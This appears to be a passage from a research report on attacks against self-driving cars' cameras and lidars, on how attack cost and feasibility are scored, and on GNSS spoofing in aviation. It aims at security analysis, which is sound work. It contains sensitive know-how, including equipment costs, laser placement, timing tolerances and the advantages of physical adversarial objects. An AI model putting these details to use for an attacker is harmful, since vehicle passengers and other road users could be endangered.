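A car doesn't necessarily hit an object that its software misses in one frame. To find out which errors matter, Zhang and colleagues traced how each type of attack would have to spread from the sensor through detection, tracking and planning before the car did anything dangerous. Two specialists each diagrammed the steps of every attack and the conditions for each step, then compared their diagrams and settled the differences. The conclusions therefore rest largely on expert judgement, although the team confirmed several new attack routes with small experiments.

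The effect of a lidar phantom can depend heavily on these conditions. In the simplest scenario, the false object has to appear close ahead for the car to brake hard, and Zhang and colleagues report that faking an object within five metres remains difficult against modern lidars and robust detectors. But if a phantom farther away seems to be moving into the car's path, the software that predicts traffic may predict a collision and make the car brake anyway. Testing only the first scenario would therefore make the car seem safer than it is, while testing only the detector would make it seem more vulnerable than it is.

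An attack's errors also have to persist across frames, because the tracker can fill occasional gaps. The protection this gives the car depends on the attack's success rate per frame, but is far from proportional to it.

Suppose a car that has not yet detected a van has three seconds in which braking would still prevent a collision. Its software processes ten frames a second, and it brakes once it detects the van in three consecutive frames. If the frames are independent, an attack that hides the van in half of them will prevent braking only about 9% of the time. An attack that hides it in 90% of frames will prevent braking about 97.5% of the time, because three detections in a row become rare. The share of frames hidden in a test therefore greatly overstates the first attack's effect on the road and understates the second's.

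Frames are unlikely to be independent, since consecutive ones show nearly the same view. An object that hid half of all vans in every frame and the other half in none would also have a 50% success rate per frame, but the car would fail to brake for half the vans. To predict crashes from per-frame results, one has to know whether the misses coincide, just as with two sensors. Tu and colleagues counted each vehicle in each frame as a separate case, so their 50% could reflect independent misses, fully correlated ones, or something in between.

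Cao and colleagues went furthest towards closing this gap. They ran Apollo in a driving simulator at 30 km/h on a single-lane road, with a cone in the middle of the lane. The simulated car stopped for the normal cone in all 100 runs and hit the altered one in all 100. The logs show that both the camera and the lidar networks missed the altered cone in every frame, so the tracker never received a correct detection.

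That shows an error in both sensors can pass through a complete driving system and cause a collision. But the 100 runs used the same cone, road and software, with only small random differences in timing and in the car's path. The result is therefore repeatable in that setting, but the runs give little idea of what would happen on another road or with another car. Cao and colleagues didn't attempt a full test on a real vehicle because of the cost and danger, and they left learned fusion for later work.

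An attack that works in the laboratory may not work on a commercial car. The manufacturer may use different networks from Apollo's, check detections against a map, or have a separate emergency brake, and any of these might stop the attack. As long as companies keep their fusion software closed, outsiders can't study open-source systems to find out whether they would.

### What a success rate leaves out

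The figures of 18 out of 20 and 50% each describe a finished attack by specialists who knew the software and chose the scenes, so neither is the chance that a car will miss an object that someone has tampered with. Estimating how often such attacks would succeed on the road would also require knowing how many people try, how much they know and which cars they pick. Published attacks are a poor sample for this estimate, because researchers probably publish more of their successes than of their failures.

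A single object that fools both a camera and a lidar is enough to show that an attacker can make them fail together, though even many such objects wouldn't show how often this happens. Engineers therefore can't simply assume in a safety case that one sensor will remain reliable under attack. A second sensor can still help, as Tu's results for lidar attacks show.

The success rates also leave out the work needed before the test, including what an outsider would have to do to get access to the software's internal workings. Cao and colleagues compared their method, which uses that access, with a trial-and-error search that doesn't need the software's gradients, the information about how each small change of shape would affect the result. The trial-and-error search produced 2,000 candidate cones for each scene and succeeded in 9% of scenes. Their method produced half as many and succeeded in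 all of them. A better search might do well without gradients, but in this comparison the attack worked reliably only with access to the software.

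## What an attack costs and how added sensors change it

Attack cost is the money, time, skill, knowledge and access an attack requires, plus the risk of being caught. Money alone is a poor measure, because someone who buys a cheap laser can't spoof a lidar without knowing how to time the pulses. Engineers usually score each component separately and add the scores, so they can compare attacks as different as a printed patch and a laser.

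### How engineers score an attack

ISO/SAE 21434 is the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. As *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) explains, analysts who follow it rate the harm an attack would do and how feasible the attack is, then combine the two into a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard doesn't prescribe a way to rate feasibility, but an annex gives three examples. One adds up points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment.

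The standard adapts this approach from a method that laboratories use to test the security of computer products. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the handbook for that method, assigns these points:

| Factor | Lowest | In between | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4; up to three months: 10 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3; expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
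| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3; sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1; moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4; bespoke: 7 | Several bespoke types: 9 |

The risk of being caught is counted under the window of opportunity rather than in a row of its own, since an attacker who needs access to the target for a month is more likely to be noticed than one who needs it for an hour.

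Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, give the feasibility levels that ISO/SAE 21434 assigns to point totals. An attack with up to 13 points has high feasibility, one with 14 to 19 medium, one with 20 to 24 low, and one with 25 or more very low. In an example from the Common Criteria handbook, a layman guesses a four-digit access code at 60 attempts an hour, which takes 42 hours on average and scores only one point.

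An attack that scores 20 points doesn't necessarily take twice the resources of one that scores 10. The handbook says its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for other technologies. Attackers can also trade one factor for another, for instance by buying better equipment to save time.

Ratings also depend on the method. Röttgermann and colleagues compared the five-factor score with HEAVENS, an older automotive method that leaves out elapsed time, so they had to estimate the time score from the other four factors. The two methods gave the same level of feasibility in 189 of 256 possible combinations and never differed by more than one level. Another of the standard's three examples rates feasibility only by how remotely the attacker can operate, and *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) notes that more remote attacks get higher ratings.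 Sticking a patch on a van requires being there in person, so this approach would probably rate the attack as hard to carry out, even if the patch is cheap.

### Scoring a patch and a laser

Published attacks are hard to compare because researchers make different assumptions about what the attacker has and knows. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, found this in 42 papers on camera security and used ISO/SAE 21434 to rate the attacks consistently. One of their eight attack classes covers printed images, stickers and shaped objects that an attacker places in the scene, such as the patch on the van's rear doors.

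*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes a very different attack, in which someone at the roadside or in another vehicle aims a laser at the car's lidar and makes it detect a nonexistent vehicle five to eight metres ahead. The table scores both attacks using Common Criteria points. The scores are rough estimates for illustration, not published ratings.

| Factor | Printed patch against a camera | Laser phantom against a lidar |
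|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Sensitive: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 18 (medium feasibility) | 15 (medium feasibility) |

The patch gets 7 points for knowledge, assuming that the attacker needs the car's detection network and the manufacturer keeps it secret. If the car runs open-source software, the total falls to 11 and the attack becomes highly feasible. The camera is then easier to deceive than the lidar, which is the easier target when the software is secret.

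The laser attack scores zero points for knowledge because it works without access to the detection network. An earlier version needed that access, which would have brought its total to 22, or low feasibility. Researchers made the attack easier by removing that requirement, though the equipment got no cheaper.

Suppose an attacker wants to hide the van from both sensors, using the patch on the camera and a laser on the lidar, and that hiding with a laser scores the same as creating a phantom. Under Common Criteria, the evaluator would score the combined attack as a whole rather than add 18 and 15. The need for experts in two fields scores 8 points instead of 6, and two months' work scores 7 instead of 4. The attacker still needs sensitive knowledge about the camera's network, easy access and one set of specialised equipment, so the combined attack scores 27, which is very low feasibility.

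*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes software that instead scores every step of an attack and gives the whole attack the score of its hardest step. The combined attack would then score 18, the same as the patch alone. This is reasonable if someone who can manage the hardest step can do the others with little extra effort. But it ignores the extra work when an attacker needs two unrelated skills, so a second sensor raises the score only if it is harder to deceive than the first.

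The combined attack may not determine the car's rating, because ISO/SAE 21434 suggests using the rating of the most feasible attack when several could cause the same harm. A single shaped object that deceives both camera and lidar would need about a month, one expert, sensitive knowledge and fairly ordinary equipment, so it would also score about 18. If such an object exists, the car's rating stays at medium, however hard it is to combine a patch with a laser.

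### The ratio that measures what a sensor adds

To find out how much combining sensors raises the cost of an attack, one has to compare the cheapest attacks:

cost ratio = cheapest successful attack on the fused system ÷ cheapest successful attack on the best single sensor

The effect of fusion on attack cost can be expressed as a ratio: the cost of the cheapest attack on the fused system divided by the cost of the cheapest attack on its best single sensor. The best sensor is the one whose cheapest attack costs the most. Both attacks must have the same goal, such as hiding a van, and the same chance of success. A ratio of 2 means that fusion has doubled the attacker's cost, and a ratio below 1 means that the fused system is cheaper to attack than its best sensor alone.

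Suppose it costs $1,000 to hide a van from the camera and $5,000 to hide it from the lidar. These invented figures could lead to very different ratios:

| What works against the fused system | Cheapest attack | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Only separate attacks on both sensors | $6,000 | 1.2 |
| One object that deceives both | $5,200 | 1.04 |
| Deceiving the camera alone | $1,000 | 0.2 |

In the top row, the second sensor adds the full cost of deceiving it. If the two costs only add up, the ratio for two sensors is at most 2, and it reaches 2 only when both sensors cost the same to deceive. The ratio can be higher if making the two deceptions agree adds a further cost.

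Adding this lidar to a camera-only car would raise the cost of hiding a van from $1,000 to as much as $6,000. Most of that increase comes from the lidar being harder to deceive, since replacing the camera with the lidar would already raise the cost to $5,000. Using both sensors multiplies that $5,000 by at most 1.2.

The bottom row applies if the car reports a van only when both sensors detect one, or if the camera has enough weight to override the lidar. A fusion rule that makes hiding attacks harder tends to make phantom attacks easier, so the same pair of sensors can have a ratio above 1 for hiding attacks and below 1 for phantom attacks.

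The false-distance attack in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* has a ratio close to 1. The attacker places false lidar points in line with a real vehicle, so the camera image seems consistent with them. Hallyburton and colleagues say that this needs only a clear line from the laser to the lidar and one real object in the scene. They tested it with the laser behind the target vehicle, just high enough to aim over it, and could vary the distance of the false points. With the camera added, the attacker therefore has to choose a suitable position but doesn't need a second device. They had not fully demonstrated the attack with both the laser and the target vehicle moving, so it may be harder in traffic.

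Adding more sensors of the same type can also help. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) notes that spoofing several lidars at once is harder than spoofing one, but that each extra unit adds to the manufacturer's costs. The survey instead recommends lidars that vary their pulses at random and reject echoes that don't match, because this is cheap and works immediately. An attacker who can deceive one lidar can use the same method on an identical one, so a second unit mostly means that the attacker needs more equipment and has to aim at both. Manufacturers therefore need to compare how much each defence adds to an attacker's costs relative to its own price.

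The experiments on fused perception measured how often attacks succeeded, not the cost of reaching a given success rate, so they can't supply these ratios. To measure the ratios directly, researchers could give equally skilled teams the same goal and record the time and money they need against a camera, a lidar and the two combined. The results would still be only upper limits on the costs, since a better team might find a cheaper attack.

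### What the equipment has cost

Some researchers do state what their equipment cost:

| Class of attack | Year | Stated equipment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laser signals against lidar | 2015 | $49.90 for the main components |
| Laser signals against lidar | 2022 | Thousands of dollars |
| 3D-printed objects | 2022 | Hundreds of dollars for a printer |
| Electromagnetic interference with lidar | 2024 | $168, or about $2,300 for more control |
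| Mirrors against lidar | 2025 | "Low-cost", with no figure |

*A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* reports the 2015 figure, and *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View* (2022) reports the 2022 figures. The researchers had different aims, so the two laser figures don't mean that such attacks have become more expensive. In the 2015 attack, false signals made a vehicle's control unit register a large object and brake. In 2019, researchers found that object-detection neural networks made lidar spoofing difficult, so attackers needed more precise control over the false points. The expensive instrument in the 2022 survey is about the size of a microwave oven, which makes it harder to use unnoticed beside a road.

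Even within a single type of attack, the cost depends on the attacker's goal. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes electromagnetic signals that interfere with a lidar's electronics. Equipment costing $168 could disturb that lidar's measurements, remove points or switch it off, but adding false points required a $2,300 version, which was nearly 14 times as expensive. A manufacturer concerned mainly about attacks that hide real vehicles therefore can't rely on the higher cost of creating false ones.

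*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses mirrors to redirect a car's lidar pulses, which can make the car detect objects that aren't there or miss real ones. The attack is cheap because it needs no electronics or specially made parts. Its effects on driving were measured in a simulator, so we don't yet know how reliably a mirror would work in traffic.

These figures exclude the researchers' salaries, their training and the months they spent on failed attempts, so the price of the parts is a poor measure of what the first successful attack cost. In the estimate for the laser phantom, equipment accounts for 4 of the 15 points and expertise for 6.

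### Designing an attack and repeating it

*PhantomLiDAR* used high-end laboratory equipment to search a wide range of signals for ones that affected the lidar. Equipment costing $168 could then produce those signals. Designing an attack can therefore cost far more than repeating it.

If the design costs D and each use costs r, the average cost of n uses is

average cost per use = r + D/n

Suppose an attack costs $20,000 to design and $200 per use. Using it once costs $20,200, but the average cost per use falls to $400 over a hundred uses and $220 over a thousand. If the first attacker publishes the design, a second attacker doesn't have to pay for it.

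A second sensor may increase the design cost, the repeat cost or both. Suppose it doubles whichever it affects:

| What the second sensor doubles | Cost of a single use | Average cost over 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20,200 | $220 |
| Design cost | $40,200 | $240 |
| Repeat cost | $20,400 | $420 |
| Both | $40,400 | $440 |

If the attacker can deceive both sensors with one shaped object, the second sensor mainly raises the design cost. This nearly doubles the total cost of attacking one car once, but adds only 9% if the attacker uses the object a thousand times. If each attack instead requires a laser as well as a patch, the second sensor adds a burden every time, because the attacker has to bring both.

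Software updates can force attackers to pay the design cost again. If the manufacturer retrains the car's networks after every ten attacks, and each retraining makes the old design stop working, each attack costs $2,200 on average, eleven times the repeat cost. But an object designed for one version of the software sometimes works on another.

The five-factor score doesn't separate the two costs well. Under Common Criteria, elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. The handbook does assume that whoever finds a weakness will write a step-by-step script for repeating the attack on another copy of the product, and it acknowledges that people may share tools that need little expertise. If someone distributed a ready-made kit for the laser phantom, a proficient person might need only a week. By the same rough estimates, the score would fall from 15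 to 9, and the attack would move from medium to high feasibility without any change to the car.

### Three channels and a two-of-three vote

Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, calculated how diversity affects an attacker's effort in a system simple enough to solve exactly. Three sensors measure the position of an electric motor and send encrypted readings over separate channels to a controller, which accepts a reading if at least two channels agree on it. An attacker therefore has to break the encryption on two channels to forge readings, but on only one to read the messages.

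In their first scenario, the attacker tries possible secret keys one after another. This is normally hopeless, so they assume he has found a way to narrow down the possibilities. Let p be the share of the remaining keys that he can try. If all three channels use the same key, he finds it with probability p and can then forge readings on every channel.

If each channel has its own key, the attacker does best to concentrate on one channel until he breaks it, then use his remaining effort on another. He finds two keys with probability of about

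p²/2

The square appears because the attacker must find both keys, and the division by two because effort he spends on one key can't go toward the other. If he can try 10% of the keys, using separate keys instead of a shared one reduces his chance of forging readings from 10% to 0.5%. If he can try enough keys to search one channel completely, his chance is 50%, compared with certain success against a shared key.

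Separate keys can multiply the attacker's effort by much more than two, depending on how likely the attack has to be to succeed. For a 20% chance of finding both keys, he needs more than three times the effort that the same chance would require with a shared key. For a 2% chance he needs almost ten times the effort, but to be certain of success he needs only twice. Gashi and colleagues conclude that separate keys greatly strengthen encryption that is already fairly strong, but add little to weak encryption.

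In this scenario, there is no trade-off between preventing forgery and keeping the messages secret, though they expected one, because finding any single key takes as much effort as finding the shared key would have taken.

### When the suppliers' products have hidden flaws

The trade-off does appear in their second scenario, where some encryption products on the market have a fatal flaw that the attacker knows about and the buyer doesn't. Separate keys don't help here, so the buyer considers using products from three different suppliers. Let q be the probability that any given product is flawed, and assume that there are many products to choose from. If all three channels use the same product, the attacker can forge readings with probability q. With three different products, at least two have to be flawed, which happens with probability

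3q² − 2q³

If 10% of products are flawed, a buyer who picks three instead of one lowers the risk of forgery from 10% to 2.8%, because forgery then requires a majority of the three to be flawed. If half are flawed, the risk stays at 50%. When most products are flawed, picking three raises the risk. For example, if 60% are flawed, it rises from 60% to about 65%.

Messages can leak even when most products are good, because one flawed channel is enough to reveal them. If a fraction q of products is flawed, the probability of at least one flaw among three products is 1 − (1 − q)³. When 10% of products are flawed, the risk of a leak rises from 10% with one product to about 27% with three. With only two suppliers, two of the three channels share a product, so the risk of forgery stays at 10%, as with a single product, while the risk of a leak rises to 19%.

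Whether three suppliers are worthwhile depends on how much more damage a forgery does than a leak. Gashi and colleagues calculate that it has to do more than twice as much if few products are flawed, and more than eight times as much if three of the seven products on the market are flawed. They expect diversity to be the better choice for most systems that someone might want to sabotage, because forged readings can cause accidents.

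The exact numbers don't apply to cars. Gashi and his co-authors could assume that the keys were independent because the designers choose each one at random. The weaknesses of a camera and a lidar don't come from random choices, and an attacker who finds a shape that fools one sensor may learn something useful about fooling the other. The researchers acknowledge that their results would change if finding one key made the next easier to find, or if the flaws in different products were related.

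### Whether raising the cost is enough

No sensor makes an attack impossible, but people who favor adding sensors can reasonably argue that the sensors only have to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. An attacker who values success at $50,000 and has a 10% chance of it should spend at most $5,000, if he only cares about the average outcome. If a second, independent obstacle cuts his chance to 0.5% for the same effort, that effort is worth only $250 to him. He will probably give up, even though he could still succeed.

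The argument depends on how much attackers are willing to spend, which manufacturers rarely know. Common Criteria says motivation affects both the likelihood of an attack and the resources behind it, but warns that a probability is hard to derive from motivation except in extreme cases. Suppose 100 people would like to attack a car: 90 would spend up to $1,000, nine up to $10,000 and one up to $1 million. Raising the cost of an attack from $800 to $1,600 deters 90 of them, but doubling it again to $3,200 deters nobody else. A manufacturer that doesn't know the attackers' budgets can't tell which of these effects a new sensor that doubles the cost will have.

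Attacks also become less expensive over time. Later laser attacks on lidar needed less inside knowledge, and the interference described in *PhantomLiDAR* took high-end equipment to discover but only $168 worth to repeat. If the cost of an attack halves every three years, a sensor that doubles the cost gives three years of protection, but the car may stay on the road for fifteen. Gashi and colleagues raise the same concern about industrial equipment with built-in keys, since an attacker can record a few messages and spend years working on them. A manufacturer can respond with software updates, but it can't easily add a new type of sensor to cars it has already sold.

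If attacking one target takes too much effort, attackers may choose another. Gashi and colleagues count this among the benefits of raising the required effort, and it does benefit the owner of the better-protected system. But if an attacker who wants to crash any car switches from one with lidar to one with only cameras, the number of crashes stays the same and the harm moves to the second car's passengers. If every manufacturer added lidar, attackers could no longer avoid it by choosing another car, and some might give up. It is not known how many attackers would switch and how many would give up. Gashi and colleagues mention this question but don't model it.

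An attacker's ability to switch targets or methods also gives some idea of how much protection is enough. Someone who wants to harm a particular passenger can't choose another car, but he can choose a method that doesn't involve its sensors. Once deceiving the sensors costs more than the cheapest of those methods, raising the cost further does little for that passenger. This reasoning doesn't apply to an attack design that someone can reuse against thousands of cars at $220 each, because few other methods would let one attacker do so much harm so cheaply. Against that attacker, a manufacturer gains most from defences that raise the cost of every repetition.

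## Coordination and physical access as obstacles

An attacker who can deceive a camera and can also deceive a lidar may still fail against a car that uses both. A coordinated attack uses separate means on separate sensors, and the false signals have to agree. Making them agree can take more effort than producing them.

Suppose an attacker wants a car to brake for a pedestrian who isn't there, and the car brakes only if its camera and lidar both detect someone in the same place. The attacker projects an image towards the camera and sends false pulses to the lidar. To put both phantoms in the same place, he has to know roughly where the two sensors are mounted and where they point. If he is wrong about one sensor's direction by one degree, phantoms 30 metres ahead end up half a metre apart, about the width of a person.

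The attacker also has to synchronise the signals. A car rounding a corner may turn 20 degrees a second, or one degree in 50 milliseconds, so a 50-millisecond lag between the signals again puts the phantoms half a metre apart. On a straight road at 50 km/h, the car moves 70 centimetres in that time.

The attacker then has to change both signals in every frame to match a real pedestrian as the car moves, without seeing the car's data. One second later, the car is 14 metres closer, and a real pedestrian would look nearly twice as tall in the camera image and return about three and a half times as many lidar points.

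An attacker's chance of success falls quickly when he must fool two sensors over several frames. Suppose the car brakes only after five detections in a row, and each deception works in 90% of frames, independently of the other and of earlier frames. The attacker can fool either sensor alone for five frames 59% of the time, and both together 35% of the time. If the two phantoms must also line up, and have only a 50% chance of doing so in each frame, his chance drops to about 1%, and he needs some 90 attempts for one success instead of about three. If alignment instead depends on a single measurement that he gets right half the time and that holds for all five frames, his chance is 17%, or about one success in six attempts.

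Matching false signals across sensors is mainly a problem for attackers who create phantom objects. An attacker hiding a real van from both sensors has to deceive them at the same time, but he doesn't have to fake a position or convincing movement for it. An attacker creating a phantom has to match signals only if the car requires its sensors to agree, and that rule makes a real van easier to hide. The difficulty of matching signals therefore protects passengers more from needless braking than from collisions with real objects.

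### A simulated phantom pedestrian

Khan and colleagues simulated a phantom of this kind. They assumed that the attacker has no access to the software's internals but has a clear line of sight to the car from roughly 10 to 100 metres away. The attacker also needs to know approximately how the camera and lidar are aligned, and has to time the two signals to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other.

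The researchers simulated the attack without building any equipment for it. They pasted pictures of pedestrians into recorded street scenes, adjusting the size and lighting, and added a cluster of lidar points at the matching position. The points were about as dense as those from a real pedestrian. In the scene they present, the detection network gave the fake pedestrian a confidence score of 0.74 and a real car 0.43. They attribute the car's lower score to its distance from the camera.

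Khan and colleagues do not claim "end-to-end physical feasibility under all environmental conditions", and they list what the simulation leaves out. Air weakens and blurs projected light over distance. Too much light can saturate the camera, and car cameras have filters that block infrared. Real lidar spoofing also needs precise timing, whereas the simulation could put points anywhere.

A single program placed both fakes, so they lined up perfectly. The simulation therefore tests what happens after an attacker has solved the coordination problem, but doesn't estimate how hard that is. Khan and colleagues also report no success rate and no test over a sequence of frames, so their evidence does not establish their claim that the threat is practical.

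The phantom may not have required both the false lidar points and the pasted picture. The survey describes the network, PointPillars, as a fusion model but elsewhere lists it among methods that detect objects from lidar data alone. If the test used a lidar-only version, the false points produced the phantom by themselves. Repeating the test with each fake separately would settle this.

### Errors that survive the rest of the software

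After fusion, a false detection still has to get through the software that tracks objects and plans the car's path. Zhang and colleagues grade attack-induced errors by how precise, strong and sustained they are.

Precision is the attacker's control over the error. A phantom pedestrian two metres to one side may be on the pavement, where the car has no reason to brake. Weather, lighting and the attacker's ignorance of the car's exact equipment reduce precision. Strength is the size of the error compared with ordinary faults. Engineers design sensor fusion to tolerate ordinary faults, so an error of that size or smaller has little effect.

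An error also has to last, because many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts where an object should be and moves the estimate only part of the way towards each new measurement. If the filter moves the estimate a fifth of the way, a reading that is wrong by two metres shifts it by 40 centimetres in one frame. The same error sustained for five frames shifts it by 1.3 metres. Under Zhang's grading, an attack must work in at least 90% of frames to get the top grade for persistence. In one study Zhang cites, researchers found it substantially harder to sustain an error in the predicted movement of traffic for six frames than to cause it in one.

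An attacker's requirements can conflict. Phantom objects close enough to make a car brake hard are harder to fake than distant ones, because close objects fill more of the camera image and return more lidar points. A large, sudden error has a strong effect but is easy to notice, because real objects don't jump. Someone attacking a car's satellite navigation can start with a small error and increase it gradually, but must keep up the attack for longer.

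A particular car's design can also stop an attack. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which small errors in a parked car's detected position become large errors in its predicted path. This attack shouldn't work on Baidu's Apollo, one of the open-source systems that Cao and colleagues attacked, because Apollo doesn't predict paths for objects that aren't moving.

Some attacks need much less control. In a test on recorded data, Zhang and colleagues switched the label of a nearby vehicle between "car" and "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracker had discarded the car's history, and the software no longer predicted its path. In another test, they delayed the lidar data by one second, and the fused system missed a vehicle ten metres ahead. They altered the data directly, so the tests don't show how easily someone outside the car could cause these errors. But making two sensors disagree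 takes less coordination than making them agree on something false, and in some fusion systems disagreement is enough to cause errors like these.

### One object needs no coordination

An attacker who uses a solid object does not have to coordinate separate false signals to the camera and lidar, because light and laser pulses reflect from the same surface. As the car approaches, the object grows in the camera image and gets closer in the lidar data at matching rates. The attacker still needs a shape that both detection networks miss, like the cone that Cao and colleagues designed. The object stays in the road without further effort, so the error lasts, provided the shape works from every distance and angle along the car's approach.

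Precision is still a problem, because a manufactured object never matches its design exactly. But the attacker can refine the object in advance rather than beside a moving car, with as many failed attempts as his resources allow. Khan and colleagues conclude that physical attacks, which include most attacks on fused systems, are more accessible and easier to scale than interference with the sensors' signals.

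What remains is access, since the attacker has to get the object in front of the car. The kind of access he has affects how many cars he can attack and how likely someone is to catch him:

| Access | Example | Cars affected | When the attacker risks being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside, with a device | A laser aimed at a passing car | Usually one at a time | During every attack |
| Roadside, with an object | An altered cone in the lane | Every vulnerable car that passes before someone removes it | Mostly while placing it |
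| On a vehicle | Altered cargo on a van's roof, or tampering with a parked car's sensors | Cars near the van, or the car he tampered with | While fitting it, or when someone inspects the vehicle |
| Before sale | False examples in the training data | Potentially every car with that software | While altering the data, or in a later investigation |
| By software | Malware that alters sensor data | One car or a whole fleet | While breaking in, or when someone examines the software |

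Suppose each visit to the roadside carries a 5% chance that someone catches the attacker. If he attacks 20 cars with a laser on 20 separate visits, he has a 64% chance of being caught at least once. If he leaves an object in the road and 20 vulnerable cars pass it, his risk is 5% because he made only one visit. But a passing driver may move the object, and the police can examine it afterwards, while a laser leaves nothing on the road.

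An attack made before cars are sold can affect far more of them. Khan and colleagues include studies in which attackers poison a network's training data so that the network makes a mistake when a particular trigger, such as a traffic cone, is in view. One change to the data could affect every car that uses the network. But the attacker needs access to the manufacturer's data, and someone still has to put the trigger on the road.

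An attacker with software access can bypass the sensors and alter the camera and lidar data inside the car, making the changes agree without having to aim a laser. If both sensors send their data through the same compromised computer, their different physics offers little protection. Khan and colleagues suggest that malware could slowly corrupt a lidar's calibration or degrade camera images, but they found no study of such gradual damage. Manufacturers have to prevent this kind of tampering with ordinary computer security, for instance by making the car reject software updates that don't come from them.

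### Satellite navigation under attack

Attacks on cars' cameras and lidars are still mostly experiments, but aircraft encounter deliberate interference with satellite navigation every day. Because aircraft also carry other navigation equipment, they show how a mix of sensors performs under real attacks.

GPS and similar systems rely on satellites more than 20,000 kilometres away, whose signals are so weak on arrival that a transmitter on the ground can overpower them. Jamming drowns out the signals, while spoofing imitates them so that the receiver calculates a false position or time. An airliner also has an inertial system, which measures acceleration and rotation and works out the aircraft's position from a known starting point. Pilots can use radio beacons on the ground, and air traffic controllers can follow the aircraft on radar and give the crew headings to fly.

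*Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), by the airlines' trade association IATA, uses data that aircraft record automatically. Aircraft lost the GPS signal 28.1 times per thousand flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and, provisionally, 57.1 in 2025. AviationPros' *EASA and IATA Publish Comprehensive Plan to Mitigate Risks of GNSS Interference* reports that the total number of signal losses rose 220% from 2021 to 2024. The rate per flight doubled over that period, so the rest of the increase presumably comes from a larger number of recorded flights.

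There is less reliable data on spoofing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counted about 6,000 incidents in one year. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* gives the year as 2024. The RNT Foundation, a group concerned with the resilience of satellite navigation, summarized that article in *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) but gave the year as 2025. The summary adds that a quarter of the incidents happened during approach and that the true number may be 50 times higher.

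Most of the interference comes from armed forces. One transmitter can mislead every receiver in range, so its operator doesn't need to know anything about a particular aircraft. Slides from ICAO (2026), the UN's civil aviation agency, report at least seven active spoofers on one day in March 2026. Catching the operators rarely stops them, because many work for governments. IATA says some states have continued despite requests from ICAO.

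### Which backups held

On 9 November 2026, interference disrupted satellite navigation over the Netherlands and neighbouring areas for about 20 minutes. UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) reports that the interference disrupted satellite-based approaches to Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, where seven arriving flights had problems but landed safely with help from controllers. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) credits the aircraft's alternative navigation systems and says Dutch air traffic control saw no risk to safety.

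Backups don't help if they aren't available where the aircraft needs them. Pravda Ukrainy's *Thousands of passenger flight signals jammed over war zones* reports that GPS disruption prevented two Finnair aircraft from landing at Tartu, in Estonia, in 2024. The aircraft could fly without GPS, but the airport had no alternative they could use to land. Finnair suspended its flights there until the airport had installed navigation equipment that doesn't rely on GPS.

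On 14 May 2026, a small aircraft had a fatal crash on its approach to Ruidoso, New Mexico, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. According to a preliminary report by US accident investigators, cited in the Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), the jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S* (2026), from the pilot-training company FlightSafety, cautions that the report doesn't establish whether, or how much, the jamming contributed.

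EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, said that short-term measures such as raising pilots' awareness had so far mitigated the threat from GNSS interference, but that more was needed (Papageorgiou, 2026, *EASA-EUROCONTROL joint Action Plan for safe operations during GNSS interference*). His account suggests that the backups have worked partly because crews knew when to use them.

### When false positions spread

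An aircraft's GPS receiver sends its position and time to many other systems, so spoofed signals can cause errors in those systems too. The terrain warning system, for instance, compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, describes false "pull up" warnings in aircraft flying at a safe altitude. Pilots sometimes silence these warnings, and the head of an international pilots' federation fears that crews will stop trusting the system. Spoofing can therefore lead crews to ignore or switch off a safety system that still works.

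A workshop presentation from ICAO (2026) lists further effects, including weather radar that can't detect thunderstorms and the loss of some communications. It also notes that crews may be unable to stop other systems from using GPS data. In IATA's data from about 370,000 flights, receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover.

The inertial system is an attractive backup because it measures the aircraft's own motion and needs no radio signal. However, its errors build up over time, so many modern versions use GPS to correct them. According to the technology blog techntrek (2026), a false position can enter the inertial calculation through these corrections and remain there after the spoofing ends, until someone realigns the system. The blog quotes a warning from the US aviation regulator about such lingering errors. EASA (2026) also lists deviations in combined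 inertial and satellite positions among the symptoms of spoofing.

Ground beacons and controllers' radar measure the aircraft's position without using its GPS data, so a spoofed receiver can't corrupt those measurements. The inertial system works on different physics from GPS, but in many aircraft it isn't independent, because engineers connected the two to improve accuracy in normal flight. Engineers therefore have to check both how a backup measures and where its data come from to find out whether it will withstand spoofing.

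Some cars use satellite navigation to correct lidar data for the car's movement during a scan. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this to distort the lidar data, but they doubt it is practical because the attacker would need the target car's lidar data. In their own simulation, an error of less than a metre in the car's position made the software predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car, even though the camera and lidar were working correctly.

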